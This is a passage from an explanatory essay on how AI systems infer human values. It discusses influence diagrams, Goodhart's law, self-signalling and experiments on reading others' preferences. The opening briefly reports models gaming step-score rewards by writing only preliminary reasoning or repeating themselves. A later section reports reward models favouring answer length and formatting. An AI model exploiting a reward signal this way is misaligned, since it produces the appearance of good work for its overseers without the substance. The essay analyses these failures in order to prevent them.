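Similar failures have occurred in training models to reason about mathematics. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) found that when a solution's score was the sum of its step scores, a model could learn to write only preliminary thinking, which scored well, and never solve the problem. Training was more successful when a solution's score was that of its worst step, since extra good steps then add nothing. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), step scores rose as the model repeated itself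 and its accuracy fell. Tying the step scores to the final answer prevented this. Some of these failures may come from judges that score steps badly, as well as from treating good steps as ends.

### What an explicit link repairs

One remedy is to learn rewards and expectations separately. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, assume that a person scores a clip by the rewards in it plus the value she expects after its last state:

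$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

The system learns both $r$ and $V$ from her choices. Her beliefs about what will happen next go into $V$, and they can be wrong without distorting $r$. In a simulation, two people wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid, but one wrongly believed that it could pass through a wall and come out on the other side. They made different choices, and the system recovered the same rewards from both. Even in this small grid, it needed about 15,000 comparisons to recover the rewards with reasonable accuracy. Comparing clips that end in the same place speeds up learning, because the two expectations cancel out.

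The simulated people chose exactly as the method assumes. Marklund and Van Roy show that neither this method nor the two older ones reliably recovers people's goals if people instead judge clips by advantage and have false beliefs about the world. Another approach is to change the feedback. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests ways to train people and redesign the questions so that people's answers fit the system's assumption.

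Unlike a separate $V$, an influence diagram represents why the means is valuable. If the diagram has an arrow from *Vaccine* to *Flu*, the system can set Miriam's chance of flu to zero when she is immune. The vaccine's net value then falls to −5 without any new feedback from her.

This works only if the system has learned the link correctly, including what can change it. If its diagram had the arrow but no node for immunity, the system would still use the ordinary risks of 0.3 and 0.1 and book the injection. The system must also have the right terminal values. If Miriam minds flu only because she loses a week's pay, a system that treats avoiding flu as an end will overestimate the vaccine's value once her employer introduces sick pay.

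Drawing an arrow correctly also does not fix a wrong utility elsewhere in the diagram. Suppose the system has the right risks and utility for flu, but assigns the injection itself a utility of +2 instead of −5. It will still vaccinate Miriam when she is immune, and as often as it can.

### When the mistake does little harm

If the system had recorded the injection as −1, it would still be wrong, but it would not inject Miriam if she were already immune. A mistaken terminal value often changes nothing if it is smaller than the real cost of the means. The threshold for the three-state example includes this cost as $1/M$, the cost of a step at the instrumental goal divided by the final reward.

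Larger mistakes, such as the terminal value of 15, can also be harmless in an ordinary winter, when the vaccine works as usual and Miriam can have it only once.

Designers can deliberately reward a means if they make sure repeating it gains nothing. In a 1998 experiment, an agent learning to ride a bicycle earned points for moving closer to its goal, and it learned to circle the goal without arriving. A method that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published the following year avoids this by subtracting points when the agent moves away from the goal. The points from any round trip then add up to zero, so they can guide the agent towards the goal without changing which policy is best.

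## What goes wrong when a link is only evidential?

An AI system that mistakes a sign of what a person wants for a cause of it will produce the sign without bringing about what the person wants. This does no good even the first time, whereas a system that mistakes a means for an end can still do some good by accident, as it does with Miriam's first flu injection in an ordinary winter. To avoid producing mere signs, a system has to learn why the person welcomes the sign, and it can't learn that from the person's approval of the sign alone.

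### A drug for a good reading

Daniel's watch shows his resting heart rate every morning, and he gives a thumbs up to the days when it is low. His assistant knows that he wants to feel well and has noticed that he feels well more often on those days. His fitness, which varies with his habits, affects both his heart rate and how well he feels. But the assistant's diagram leaves fitness out and has a single arrow from *Low resting heart rate* to *Feeling well*, which the assistant reads as causal.

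One morning the reading is not low, so the assistant considers the drug that slows the heart and does nothing else. According to its diagram, the drug would raise Daniel's chance of feeling well from 0.356 to 0.709. Feeling well is worth 100 points to him, so the assistant calculates a gain of about 35.4 points. The real gain is 0, because the drug leaves him as unfit as he was. If the drug's price and inconvenience take away 5 points, the assistant calculates a net gain of 30.4 points, but Daniel ends up 5 points worse off.

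The same error makes the assistant undervalue things that would help. The running club raises Daniel's chance of being fit from 0.5 to 0.7, which is worth 10 points to him. With no node for fitness, the assistant credits the club only with raising his chance of a low heart rate from 0.55 to 0.69. The drug would raise that chance from 0.55 to 1, so the assistant ranks the two options in the wrong order:

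| Option, before any reading | Gain in the assistant's diagram | Real gain |
|---|---|---|
| Heart-slowing drug | 15.9 | 0 |
| Running club | 4.9 | 10 |

This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. *Goodhart Taxonomy* (Scott Garrabrant, 2017) separates four versions of the law, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) develops them. In the causal version, a measure and a goal are correlated but the measure does not cause the goal, so someone can raise the measure without changing the goal. Garrabrant's example is a person who wants to be taller, notices that good basketball players are tall, and takes up basketball.

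The other versions need noise in the measure, extreme values, or someone gaming it. But Daniel's watch is accurate, the reading is ordinary, and nobody is trying to fool the assistant. More mornings of data would make the figure of 35.4 more precise without correcting it.

People can make the same mistake. A Stanford University News Service press release describes philosophers and psychologists discussing a finding that bald men had more heart disease. Nobody had proposed that baldness harms the heart, and one theory traced both to male hormones. The philosopher Kent Bach still expected that some men who had not minded being bald would start treating it.

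### Four reasons for the same approval

Daniel may know that a low heart rate is only a sign of fitness. In that case, his thumbs up means he is glad of the news. The assistant should assign utility to feeling well, not to the heart rate itself, and look for ways to improve his fitness.

It should also keep the watch's reading accurate, because an accurate reading can help Daniel decide whether to join the running club. Suppose the club makes an unfit member fit with probability 0.4 and does nothing for someone who is already fit, which raises his overall chance of being fit from 0.5 to 0.7. Before counting effort, joining is worth 20 points to him if he is unfit and nothing if he is fit. If the effort subtracts 12 points, he should not join without a reading, since the expected benefit is only 10. After a high reading he is unfit with probability 0.889, so the expected benefit rises to 17.8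 and he should join. He gets a high reading 45% of the time, so the watch is worth 0.45 × 5.8 = 2.6 points to him. If he took the drug every morning, the watch would always show a low heart rate and he would lose those 2.6 points.

Alternatively, Daniel may wrongly believe that a slow heart makes people feel well. He would then ask for the drug himself. The assistant should still give the heart rate no utility of its own. It should put the causal arrow from heart rate to feeling well in its model of Daniel's beliefs, not in its model of the world.

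Or he may have come to value the number for itself. After years of checking his watch, he might take pleasure in a low reading even if he learned that it meant nothing. Then the diagram needs a utility node for the heart rate. If the pleasure is worth 6 points, the drug's benefit is 6, not 35.4. The assistant should check what he is proud of, though, because he may value only a heart rate that he has earned by training, in which case the drug would be worth nothing to him.

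The fourth possibility is a constitutive link. Freedom from pain, for example, is part of feeling well, so a painkiller gives Daniel part of what he wants. An assistant that had learned to distrust all correlates of feeling well would be wrong to withhold the painkiller.

How much each part of feeling well is worth depends on how the parts combine. Suppose they add up, with 40 points for freedom from pain and 60 for having energy. Relieving a patient's pain is then worth 40 points, but a painkiller that also leaves him exhausted makes him 20 points worse off. If he instead needs both parts to feel well at all, relieving his pain is worth 100 points when he has energy and nothing when he does not.

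Whether a link is constitutive can also depend on what a person means by a word. If part of what Daniel means by "fit" is having a slow heartbeat, the drug makes him fitter in that respect. But it does not give him the part of fitness that makes people feel well.

### When the person is wrong about the cause

Better inference cannot settle whether an AI system should help someone pursue what he values because of a false belief. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who values smoking because he falsely believes that it has a negligible effect on his health, and who would not smoke otherwise.

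An influence diagram at least makes the alternatives precise. Suppose the smoker gets 10 points of enjoyment from smoking and thinks it lowers his expected health by 2 points, when it really lowers it by 50. Smoking is then worth 10 − 2 = 8 points by his own beliefs, but 10 − 50 = −40 points by the true probabilities. Both figures use his terminal values, so neither replaces them with the system's. A record of what he buys would support only the first figure.

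The case for serving the informed want is that the smoker already cares about his health, and cigarettes do not serve that concern. The philosopher Bernard Williams, whom de Font-Reaulx cites, gives a starker example of a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to pour himself petrol because he thinks it is gin. Handing him the tonic would satisfy his request but none of his other wants.

The case for serving the actual want is that people are entitled to run their own lives, and the system may be the one that is mistaken. It is also hard to check from outside what he would want if he knew better. A system with a wrong model of health could override a great many people while predicting that they would benefit.

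When there is time to talk, the system can avoid much of the conflict by telling the person the truth. If Daniel loses interest in the drug after hearing that it changes only the reading, the two wants agree. If he still wants it, the assistant learns that either he does not believe the explanation or the number matters to him for its own sake.

This does not work when the person is unreachable or a decision is urgent. It also assumes that information changes only beliefs about means. Someone who learns how a farm treats its animals may start to care about animals. That changes their terminal values, so there is no longer a fixed set of values from which to calculate what they would want if informed. Daniel's case is easier because the correction only deletes an arrow.

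The assistant has no reason to suggest the drug to Daniel, because nothing he values supports it. But if he knows the facts and asks for it anyway, the assistant needs a further reason to refuse, such as a danger to his health.

### Telling the explanations apart

To choose among these responses, the assistant has to infer why Daniel values a low heart rate. If we set constitutive links aside for now, he might value it for itself, as a cause of feeling well, or as a sign of feeling well. We will assume these three hypotheses are equally likely.

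His thumbs up for a naturally low reading does not help the assistant tell the three hypotheses apart. He would approve with the same probability under each, say 0.9, so each hypothesis keeps its probability of one third no matter how many such readings he approves.

The assistant learns more by asking about a low heart rate that the drug produced. Suppose Daniel would approve of this with probability 0.9 if he values the heart rate for itself or as a cause, and with probability 0.1 if he values it as a sign. If he disapproves, Bayes' rule gives

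$$P(\text{sign} \mid \text{disapproves}) = \frac{0.9}{0.1 + 0.1 + 0.9} = 0.82$$

If he approves, the probability of the sign hypothesis falls to 0.05, but the other two hypotheses are tied at 0.47. Both predict that he would want the drug.

Another question separates them: "If you were going to feel exactly as well either way, would you still want your heart rate to be low?" Holding *Feeling well* fixed removes any value that the heart rate has as a means to it. Suppose Daniel says yes with probability 0.9 if he values the number for itself and 0.1 otherwise. The possible results are:

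| What Daniel has done | For itself | As a cause | As a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved of natural low readings | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Then disapproved of a drug-induced one | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| Approved of the drug-induced one instead | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Approved of it, and still wants it with *Feeling well* fixed | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Approved of it, but does not care with *Feeling well* fixed | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.09 |

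The same question can also reveal a constitutive link, because it makes no sense when the link is constitutive. If the assistant asked Daniel whether he would still want to be free of pain if he felt just as well with it, he could fairly answer that he would not feel as well with the pain.

Both questions can mislead. Daniel may dislike taking pills and refuse the drug whatever he thinks about his heart. If this lowers the probability of approval to 0.5 under the first two hypotheses, his disapproval raises the probability of the sign hypothesis only to 0.47. The assistant could ask about an imaginary drug with no cost or side effects, or check how he feels about pills in general.

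If Daniel also values fitness for its own sake, he might say yes to the second question without valuing the number for itself. Even on days when he feels well, a low reading is good news about his fitness, because it raises the probability that he is fit from 0.73 to 0.92. The question has to hold fixed everything else he cares about, and the assistant may not know what that includes.

### People who act for good news

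The figure of 0.1 rests on the assumption that someone who values a sign as evidence will seldom want to fake it. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested whether people behave this way. They asked 38 undergraduates to hold a forearm in circulating cold water before and after exercise. According to Dean (2023), in *Self-Deception In Psychology*, the experimenters told the students that there are two types of heart, one of which brings better health and a longer life. They told half the students that people with the better heart tolerate cold water for longer after exercise, and the other half that they tolerate it for less time.

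People can't change the type of heart they were born with by keeping an arm in water. Yet on the second test, the students' tolerance shifted in the direction they had learned to associate with a long life. Afterwards, 29 of the 38 denied changing their time on purpose, and 9 admitted it. Dean reports that 60% of those who denied it believed they had the healthier heart, compared with 20% of those who admitted it. The denial seems to matter, because a student who knows she faked the sign can take little comfort from it.

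In the second experiment, according to Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a set of old graduate-student notes, 315 undergraduates read about an imaginary election in which two parties had 4 million supporters each and another 4 million voters were independent. Some read that the independents would decide the result. Others read that the independents would split evenly, so the party with more of its supporters voting would win. A single vote has the same effect in both versions, but only in the second could a supporter take her own decision to vote as a sign that her side would win. More students said they would vote in that version. Because the election was imaginary, this result is weaker evidence about behaviour than the result of the cold-water experiment.

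Other researchers have found the same basic effect in different settings. *Effort denial in self-deception* (Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman, 2014) reports that women changed their tolerance of pain when they thought it indicated how good their skin would become, while their reports of effort went in the opposite direction. The same pattern appeared when people searched for hidden pictures in a task that supposedly measured self-control.

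It is less clear what goes on in people's minds when they do this. Quattrone and Tversky thought that many of the students who denied shifting their tolerance also believed, unconsciously, that they had. Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, replies that the data don't require this second belief. The wish for a healthy heart, and the belief that a change would be evidence of one, could lead students to hold on longer without believing at any level that they were trying to. On either account, the students' sincere statements about their own reasons were false. An AI system that relied on stated reasons would have drawn the wrong conclusion from most of them.

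### What an AI would infer from this

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, offer a formula for such behaviour. A person cares about some trait of her own that she cannot observe directly. Her actions give her evidence about it, and she enjoys good news. Write $x$ for what she chooses, $t$ for a possible value of the trait and $t_0$ for its actual value. The total utility of the choice is then

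$$V(x) = u(x, t_0) + \lambda \sum_t v(t)\,P(t \mid x)$$

The first term is the ordinary utility of the outcome. The number $v(t)$ is how pleased she would be to learn that the trait is $t$, and $\lambda$ is how much weight she gives to such news. When $\lambda = 0$, she does not choose actions for the news they would give her.

This formula shows how a system that assumes causal reasoning goes wrong. Suppose Daniel finds that his watch always gives a low reading if he breathes slowly for ten minutes before looking at it. The time and effort of the exercise lower his value by 2 points. If he takes the reading at face value, the exercise raises the expected value of his news by 15.9 points, so he will do it if $\lambda$ is above about 0.13.

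An assistant that assumed $\lambda = 0$ would see him give up 2 points every morning to raise the chance of a low reading from 0.55 to 1. It would infer that he values a low heart rate at 2 / 0.45 = 4.4 points at least, either in itself or for what it causes. The drug would then look like a convenient way to save him ten minutes a day.

Everyday purchases can mislead a system in the same way. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe a study by Ravi Dhar and Klaus Wertenbroch in which people would pay relatively more for wholesome foods like apples when the alternatives included treats like cookies. Picking an apple is a sign of self-control only when the alternatives include treats. A shopping assistant that ignored this would overestimate how much its user likes apples.

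The remedy is to infer $\lambda$ along with the utilities. This weakens some of the earlier conclusions. If half of the people who value a low heart rate as a sign would still take the drug for the pleasure of a good reading, the sign hypothesis has probability 0.22 instead of 0.05 after Daniel approves of the drug, and 0.71 instead of 0.82 after he disapproves.

The wording of the question should matter too. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, argue that people deceive themselves in this way when a situation is vague enough for them to treat something they did as something they merely observed. They tested the idea in four dot-tracking experiments. If they are right, Daniel is more likely to fool himself with a breathing exercise, which might be relaxing him anyway, than with a drug that his assistant has said changes only the reading. His answer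 to a precise hypothetical question would then be better evidence of his values than his morning routine.

In Mijović-Prelec and Prelec's model, a person who knows about the trick finds her own signals less believable, but she may keep producing them as a kind of ritual. Daniel could know that the breathing exercise makes his reading meaningless and still be unable to bring himself to check the watch without it.

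### Can acting for good news be rational?

Followers of evidential decision theory choose the act that would be the best news. They can object that it is sometimes right to choose an act for the evidence it gives. Their theory does not recommend the heart-slowing drug, because taking it gives no evidence about Daniel's fitness.

They can similarly say that a student who knows she is holding on in the cold water because she wants a good result learns little about her heart from doing so. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed a general form of this reply in the 1980s, which became known as the tickle defence. Once a person takes account of the wishes and beliefs that are moving her, she often learns nothing more from the act itself. On this view, the students who shifted their tolerance misread the evidence, and their behaviour can't be justified by evidential decision theory.

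The evidential theory does recommend choosing an act because it is evidence of a good outcome, if it is still evidence after the person has taken account of her motives, as in Newcomb's problem. Voting may be another case. Suppose a supporter's side has a 0.6 chance of winning if she votes and 0.4 if she doesn't, because like-minded people tend to decide as she does. Victory is worth 100 points to her, and the effort of voting takes away 5. On the evidential theory, the 0.2 difference in probability is worth 20 points, so voting is better by 20 − 5 = 15. On the causal theory, voting loses her 5 points because her single vote changes almost nothing. The dispute depends partly on whether 0.6 and 0.4 are still the right figures once she knows her own reasons. If she could already predict from her enthusiasm that others like her would vote, her final decision adds little evidence.

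In the Stanford press release, the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy goes further and describes two forms of rationality, one that aims to bring about future benefits and another that aims to provide evidence of one's salvation. His example is Calvinists, who believed that God had chosen the saved at birth and that good works could not alter the choice. They still considered good works as essential as Catholics did, as a sign that they were among the chosen. Dupuy thinks acting for such evidence may be equally valid, especially when people cannot know the causes of what will happen to them. A causal decision theorist would reply that the works might be worth doing for other reasons, but that they take effort and do nothing to bring about salvation.

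Psychologists have tended to treat such behaviour as a failure to think a problem through. *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992) interprets responses to Newcomb's problem this way and discusses "quasi-magical thinking". It also reports that people playing a game against an opponent cooperated more often when they did not know what the opponent had done. Acting for news could also explain this, because a player's choice can be good news about her opponent only while she does not know the opponent's choice.

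An AI system can learn from people on either side of the debate without settling it. Suppose it sees someone take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem and assumes that he reasons causally. He has given up $1,000 that he could also have taken, so the system must conclude that he made a mistake, that he does not want the money, or that he thinks his choice can change what is in the box. All three conclusions may be false. If the system also gave some probability to the possibility that he follows the evidential theory, it could explain the choice and still infer that he likes money.

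### Reward models that learn the sign

Developers of language models already have a version of Daniel's problem. They train a reward model on people's comparisons to predict which of two answers a person will prefer, then train a language model to score well on it. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) cites earlier findings that reward models can respond to an answer's length or formatting instead of the qualities that led people to prefer it. If good answers in the training data tend to be long, length is a sign of quality, but a language model can make an answer longer without making it better.

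Kobalczyk and van der Schaar first examined what happens when two qualities of an answer are correlated. They took answers with scores for truthfulness and for following instructions, and defined the preferred answer by a formula that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instructions three quarters. They then trained reward models on sets of 15,000 comparisons that differed only in how strongly the two qualities went together. The models saw only the text and the preferences. The table shows how often they picked the preferred answer in new comparisons, where guessing would give 50%:

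| Correlation in training | Comparisons like those in training | Comparisons with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

A developer who tested the models only on familiar comparisons would see a fall of less than two points, but the fall was almost seven points on comparisons where the two qualities conflicted. The row for 0.6 is the most realistic, since the correlation across the whole original dataset was 0.63.

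Only some comparisons show whether people care more about truthfulness or about following instructions. If one answer is better in both respects, people will prefer it however they weigh the two. The informative comparisons are those in which one answer is more truthful and the other follows the instructions better. In a simplified mathematical version of the experiment, these make up half of all comparisons when the two qualities are uncorrelated, but only 14% when their correlation is 0.9.

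Both qualities determined the preferences in that experiment, so neither was merely a sign of them. A second experiment, closer to Daniel's case, used a dataset in which some people judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The first group mostly wrote ordinary requests for help, while the second wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The type of prompt was therefore a sign of what the judge cared about, and a reward model could learn to rely on it.

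To test whether models did, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version of the dataset with artificial labels. These supplied judgements the original lacked, such as what someone who cared about helpfulness would prefer when the prompt was of the harmful type, and the reverse. They varied how often the type of prompt matched the judge's aim in training, from 50%, where the type carried no information about the aim, to 100%.

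The study compared three designs. The first gave the model the text and a label for the judge's aim. The second built one shared description of the text and passed it to two predictors, one for each aim. The third added to the second design another network, trained to predict the judge's aim from the shared description. The main network learned to predict preferences while making this other network's predictions fail, which discouraged it from storing the type of prompt in the description.

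The separate predictors did better than the simplest design on mismatched prompts, and adding the opponent improved accuracy further, especially when the match in training was strong but imperfect. When the match was perfect, all three designs scored just below 55% on mismatched prompts, barely better than guessing. No design could learn what was missing from the training data, just as the assistant could not learn from any number of natural readings how Daniel would feel about the drug. The remedy also needs a label for each judge's aim, which developers collecting ordinary feedback usually do not have.

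Another approach is to decide in advance which features are only signs. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe a 2025 method by Liu and colleagues that does this. It treats every feature of an answer that does not depend on the prompt, such as length, as spurious, and adds training data to cancel that feature's influence. This protects against a common error, but it would also ignore the preference of a user who likes short answers for their own sake.

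Kobalczyk and van der Schaar would rather change how developers collect feedback, by asking people to explain their choices briefly and by showing them pairs of answers that differ in only one feature. The second proposal is the drug question in another form, since developers set one variable from outside and ask whether the person still approves. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar did not test either proposal, and such pairs may be hard to produce. For example, a longer answer usually contains more information, so a person who prefers it may be responding to that information rather than to the length.

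## How well does the model fit real people?

Influence diagrams describe well how people interpret one another's choices. In experiments, observers work out what a stranger knows or likes much as a diagram would predict. It is less clear that diagrams describe people's values well, because some values have no fixed size, some are hard to compare and many change.

### Guessing what a player can see

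*Capturing mental state reasoning with influence diagrams* (Jern and Kemp, 2011) tested the idea with a simple game. A machine shows two different shapes, picked at random from a set of three, in Boxes 1 and 2. The player then picks any of the three shapes for Box 3 and earns 10 points for each of the other boxes that has a different shape. She sees the machine through one of three cards. One hides both boxes, another hides only Box 1, and the third hides neither.

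Fifteen undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University saw records of other players' ten-round games, which showed the shapes but not the card. After every round, the students rated how likely it was that the player had used each card. In an influence diagram of the game, the cards differ only in which boxes have an arrow into the player's decision, so the students were in effect working out which arrows to draw.

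The main model assumes that the player makes the best choice she can given what she sees, and it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each card. A player who sees both boxes never matches either. One who sees only Box 2 matches Box 1 half the time, and one who sees neither matches each box a third of the time. After one round without a match, the cards that hide nothing, Box 1 and both boxes therefore have probabilities in the ratio 1 : 1/2 : 1/3, or 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. A single match with Box 1 rules out the card that hides nothing, and a single match with Box 2 leaves only the card that hides both boxes.

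In a second experiment, 17 students judged players who could see everything. The card now came down after the choice and hid boxes from the scoring, so the cards differed in which boxes had an arrow into the utility node. The table shows how closely four models' predictions correlated with the students' average ratings:

| Model | What the player knows | What the player values |
|---|---|---|
| Influence diagram, player always chooses best | 0.95 | 0.92 |
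| Influence diagram, player chooses in proportion to expected utility | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Logic only, ruling out impossible cards | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Bayesian network with no goals | 0.86 | 0 |

The Bayesian network represents the player's choice as a chance event and learns which boxes predict it. It does fairly well at inferring what she can see, but it can't infer anything about what she values because it doesn't connect actions to utilities. Students' judgments differed from the best model's mainly after a single match with Box 2, when the students' were less certain. Several students explained that the player might have made a mistake.

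The best model makes the same predictions in both experiments, because a player who cannot see Box 1 behaves like one who does not care about it. The students knew which kind of card was in play, so they never had to work out which was true of the player. The experiments therefore do not show that people can tell ignorance from indifference, which was the difficulty in the case of Miriam and her sister.

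Jern and Kemp (2015) report four experiments in *A decision network account of reasoning about other people's choices*. People predicted others' choices in one experiment and inferred goals and knowledge from choices in the other three. Influence diagrams again fitted the results better than models without goals. But two of the experiments use data already presented at the 2011 conference, so the paper is only partly new evidence.

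### Ranking 47 choices

People also agree to a surprising extent about which choices reveal a strong preference. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) gave 85 undergraduates 47 cards. For about half the students, each card showed the bags of candy someone could choose from and the bag she took, which always contained a candy called X. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that she liked X. They ranked a choice highest if she gave up one each of four other candies for a single X. They ranked it low if she took X with three other candies when the alternative was a single candy, since she may just have wanted more candy. The other students ranked the same choices with electric shocks in place of candy, and judged how well the person could tolerate shock X.

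The model adds up the utilities of the items in each bag, assumes that people choose by the softmax rule, and reasons backwards with Bayes' rule. In a simplified version, each candy has a utility of 1 with probability 0.6 and 2 with probability 0.4, so the expected utility of X is 1.4 before anyone chooses. Four of the choices then give these results:

| Bag taken | Bags given up | Expected utility of X | Probability of the choice if no candy is better than X |
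|---|---|---|---|
| A and X | B and X | 1.40 | 0.50 |
| A and X | B | 1.45 | 0.82 |
| X | A | 1.51 | 0.59 |
| X | A, B | 1.56 | 0.42 |

The last column shows why an observer needs all of Bayes' rule. Even someone who likes X best is less likely to pick it from three bags than from two, so an observer who considered only how well a liking for X explains each choice would put the last two rows in the wrong order. She also has to consider how likely people with other tastes are to make the same choice.

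The full model was not fitted to the students' answers, but its order had a rank correlation with their average order of 0.98 for candy and 0.90 for shocks. Ranking by the last column's measure alone gave correlations of −0.51 and −0.28.

Older theories in social psychology offer a more serious rival. They describe these judgements as rules of thumb, such as "the more she gave up, the more she likes X". Jern and colleagues combined ten such features in a regression and tested it on choices that were not used to fit it. Its average correlations were 0.77 for candy and 0.69 for shocks, or 0.85 and 0.88 in a version designed to avoid overfitting. For shocks, the rules did nearly as well as the model. When the regression was fitted to each student separately, a single feature outperformed the model for 21 of the 39 students who ranked shocks. The model therefore described many individuals less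 well than the average suggests.

The rules can conflict. Suppose Lee takes X and A and gives up two bags of two candies each, while Rachel takes X alone and gives up two bags of one candy each. Lee gave up more, but Rachel's choice is more direct evidence that she likes X. The older theories could not predict which of these facts would matter more. The model predicts that Rachel probably likes X more, and the 20 people who compared this pair online tended to agree. They were part of an experiment with 160 participants and eight such comparisons, and the model predicted the direction of all eight.

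In a final experiment, 30 people judged whether repeated choices are stronger evidence than single ones. If everyone always picked what she liked best, seeing the same choice again would add nothing. Participants thought that it did add something, as the softmax model predicts. In the shape game, by contrast, they expected almost perfect play. One explanation is that the rules of the game determine the best move, whereas someone choosing candy may have reasons that an observer can't see, such as wanting a change. (Anyone who needs the exact figures should also check the journal's one-page *Corrigendum* (2018).)

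A similar model also fits children's judgements. Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The Child as Econometrician*, used it to explain results from three earlier papers on how young children learn what other people like. The fit with people's explanations is more mixed. Jern, Derrow-Pinion and Piergiovanni (2021) asked people to rate or write explanations of someone's behaviour. People favoured explanations that were simple and made the behaviour rational when these concerned what the person liked, but simplicity seemed not to matter when they concerned what the person knew.

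### From reading choices to having values

These experiments show that people interpret others as if they were using influence diagrams, but not that anyone's values are stored in that form or that observers have diagrams in their heads. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that nobody can infer values from behaviour without assumptions, and that people must share some of these assumptions. The average student's candy ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the group's, which is evidence that they do, though a shared way of interpreting people can still be wrong.

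The tasks were also much simpler than the uses proposed for AI. In both the shape game and the candy rankings, the choice led directly to something with utility. Neither task had a chain like the one from vaccine to flu to a week in bed, so neither tested whether observers distinguish means from ends.

*Theory of mind on demand* offers some evidence about the missing links. Participants explained how they knew what someone close to them thought or wanted, and they often based one inference on another. One participant inferred that their mother intended to be a good wife, partly because this was important to her. Hagmayer and Sloman, in *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions*, studied people making decisions for themselves. Their four experiments support a causal account of choice, in which people treat their own choices as interventions. This favours the causal reading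 of the arrows out of a decision, although the students who kept their arms in cold water acted on a link that was only diagnostic.

People's mistakes also vary with the difficulty of the decision. Zhu, Peterson and Griffiths (2025) analysed more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 two-player games and found that how well people responded, and how well they reasoned about the other player, depended heavily on the game's complexity. A softmax model with one fixed value of $\beta$ would miss this. A system could instead let $\beta$ fall as decisions get harder, so that it would treat Miriam's choice between two pensions as weaker evidence of her values than her choice between two sandwiches.

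Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, recommend also modelling the limits of time and attention that lead people to make mistakes. Their deeper objection is that people's values may not have the form of a utility function.

### Values without a fixed size

According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and the result can depend on the context. Context alone is easy to add to a diagram. If Miriam plays the violin, she may count a sore arm as a loss of 5 points in an ordinary week and 25 in the week of a recital. A node for the recital, with an arrow into *Injection*, represents this difference exactly.

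A bigger problem is that people may construct their preferences when asked about them. Suppose Miriam says that flu is as bad as eight injections, then remembers having flu last January and changes her answer to twenty. Perhaps she had no number until someone asked, and each answer came from whatever she was thinking about at the time. A Bayesian system would usually still treat the two answers as noisy reports of one true number.

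One reply is that her reasons may be more stable than the weights she gives them. Both times, she disliked flu because it makes her feel wretched, and the memory only brought that reason to mind. A diagram can keep the reason as a node and treat the number as provisional. This helps the assistant as long as its advice is the same for any number she might give. If flu is as bad as eight injections, it is 40 points bad, and the vaccine is worth 0.2 × 40 − 5 = 3 points to her. If flu is as bad as twenty, the vaccine is worth 15 points, so she should have it either way.

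Some values may also be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and yet they are not equally good. Daniel has job offers as a teacher and as a musician, and he prefers neither. If he valued the jobs exactly equally, a slightly higher teaching salary would make him prefer teaching. It doesn't, so no single pair of numbers, one for each job, can represent his attitude.

One remedy Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest is to express utility as a range of numbers. Suppose the teaching job is somewhere between 10 points worse and 10 points better than the music job. A pay rise worth 2 points moves the range to between −8 and 12, which still includes zero, so he still has no preference. A rise worth 15 points moves it to between 5 and 25, so he should teach. The same method works in an influence diagram if the utility tables contain ranges. The assistant recommends an option only if it is best for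 every number in the range, and otherwise leaves the choice to him.

Such a range differs from uncertainty about a definite number. If the assistant is unsure how much Daniel likes teaching, it can ask more questions or use an average. But if his values are incomparable, there is nothing more to find out, and an assistant that used an average would be making the decision for him without any basis in his values. The two cases look much alike to an observer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that learning a single reward function suits only narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value off against another.

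### Duties, history and character

People care about more than outcomes. Suppose Miriam has promised a friend with a newborn baby that she will get the flu vaccine, and then learns that this year's vaccine does not work. Staying at home is now the better choice under her original diagram, with an expected utility of −30 compared with −35 for getting the injection. She may still think she ought to keep her promise.

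The usual reply is to count keeping the promise as part of the outcome. If a broken promise subtracts 20 points, staying at home falls to −50 and she should have the injection. A diagram can include fairness and reputation in the same way. Observers also seem to consider such motives. In *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, people read about contestants in the television game "Split or Steal". When a contestant cooperated, they inferred that he probably cared less about money and was more reluctant to end up with more than the other player. A model with utilities for money, inequality and reputation produced very similar inferences.

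But duties may not add up like quantities. If each broken promise subtracts 20 points, breaking one promise scores higher whenever it would prevent Miriam from breaking two others later. Many people would say that she should keep the promise in front of her. The modeller can assign utility only to that promise, or remove the options that break it, as GUIDE removed portfolios that broke a client's firm rules. However, a strict rule is hard to apply when the future is uncertain, because almost anything Miriam does carries some risk of making her break a promise. A rule against every such risk would leave her with almost no options.

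Preferences that depend on the past need more nodes. If someone wants to alternate Christmases between her parents, the value of visiting her father this year depends on where she went last year. An arrow from last year's visit to this year's utility can represent that, but a utility node that depended on ten yes-or-no facts about her past would need a table of 1,024 numbers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention reward machines, which track only the parts of the past that matter.

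### Wanting to believe something

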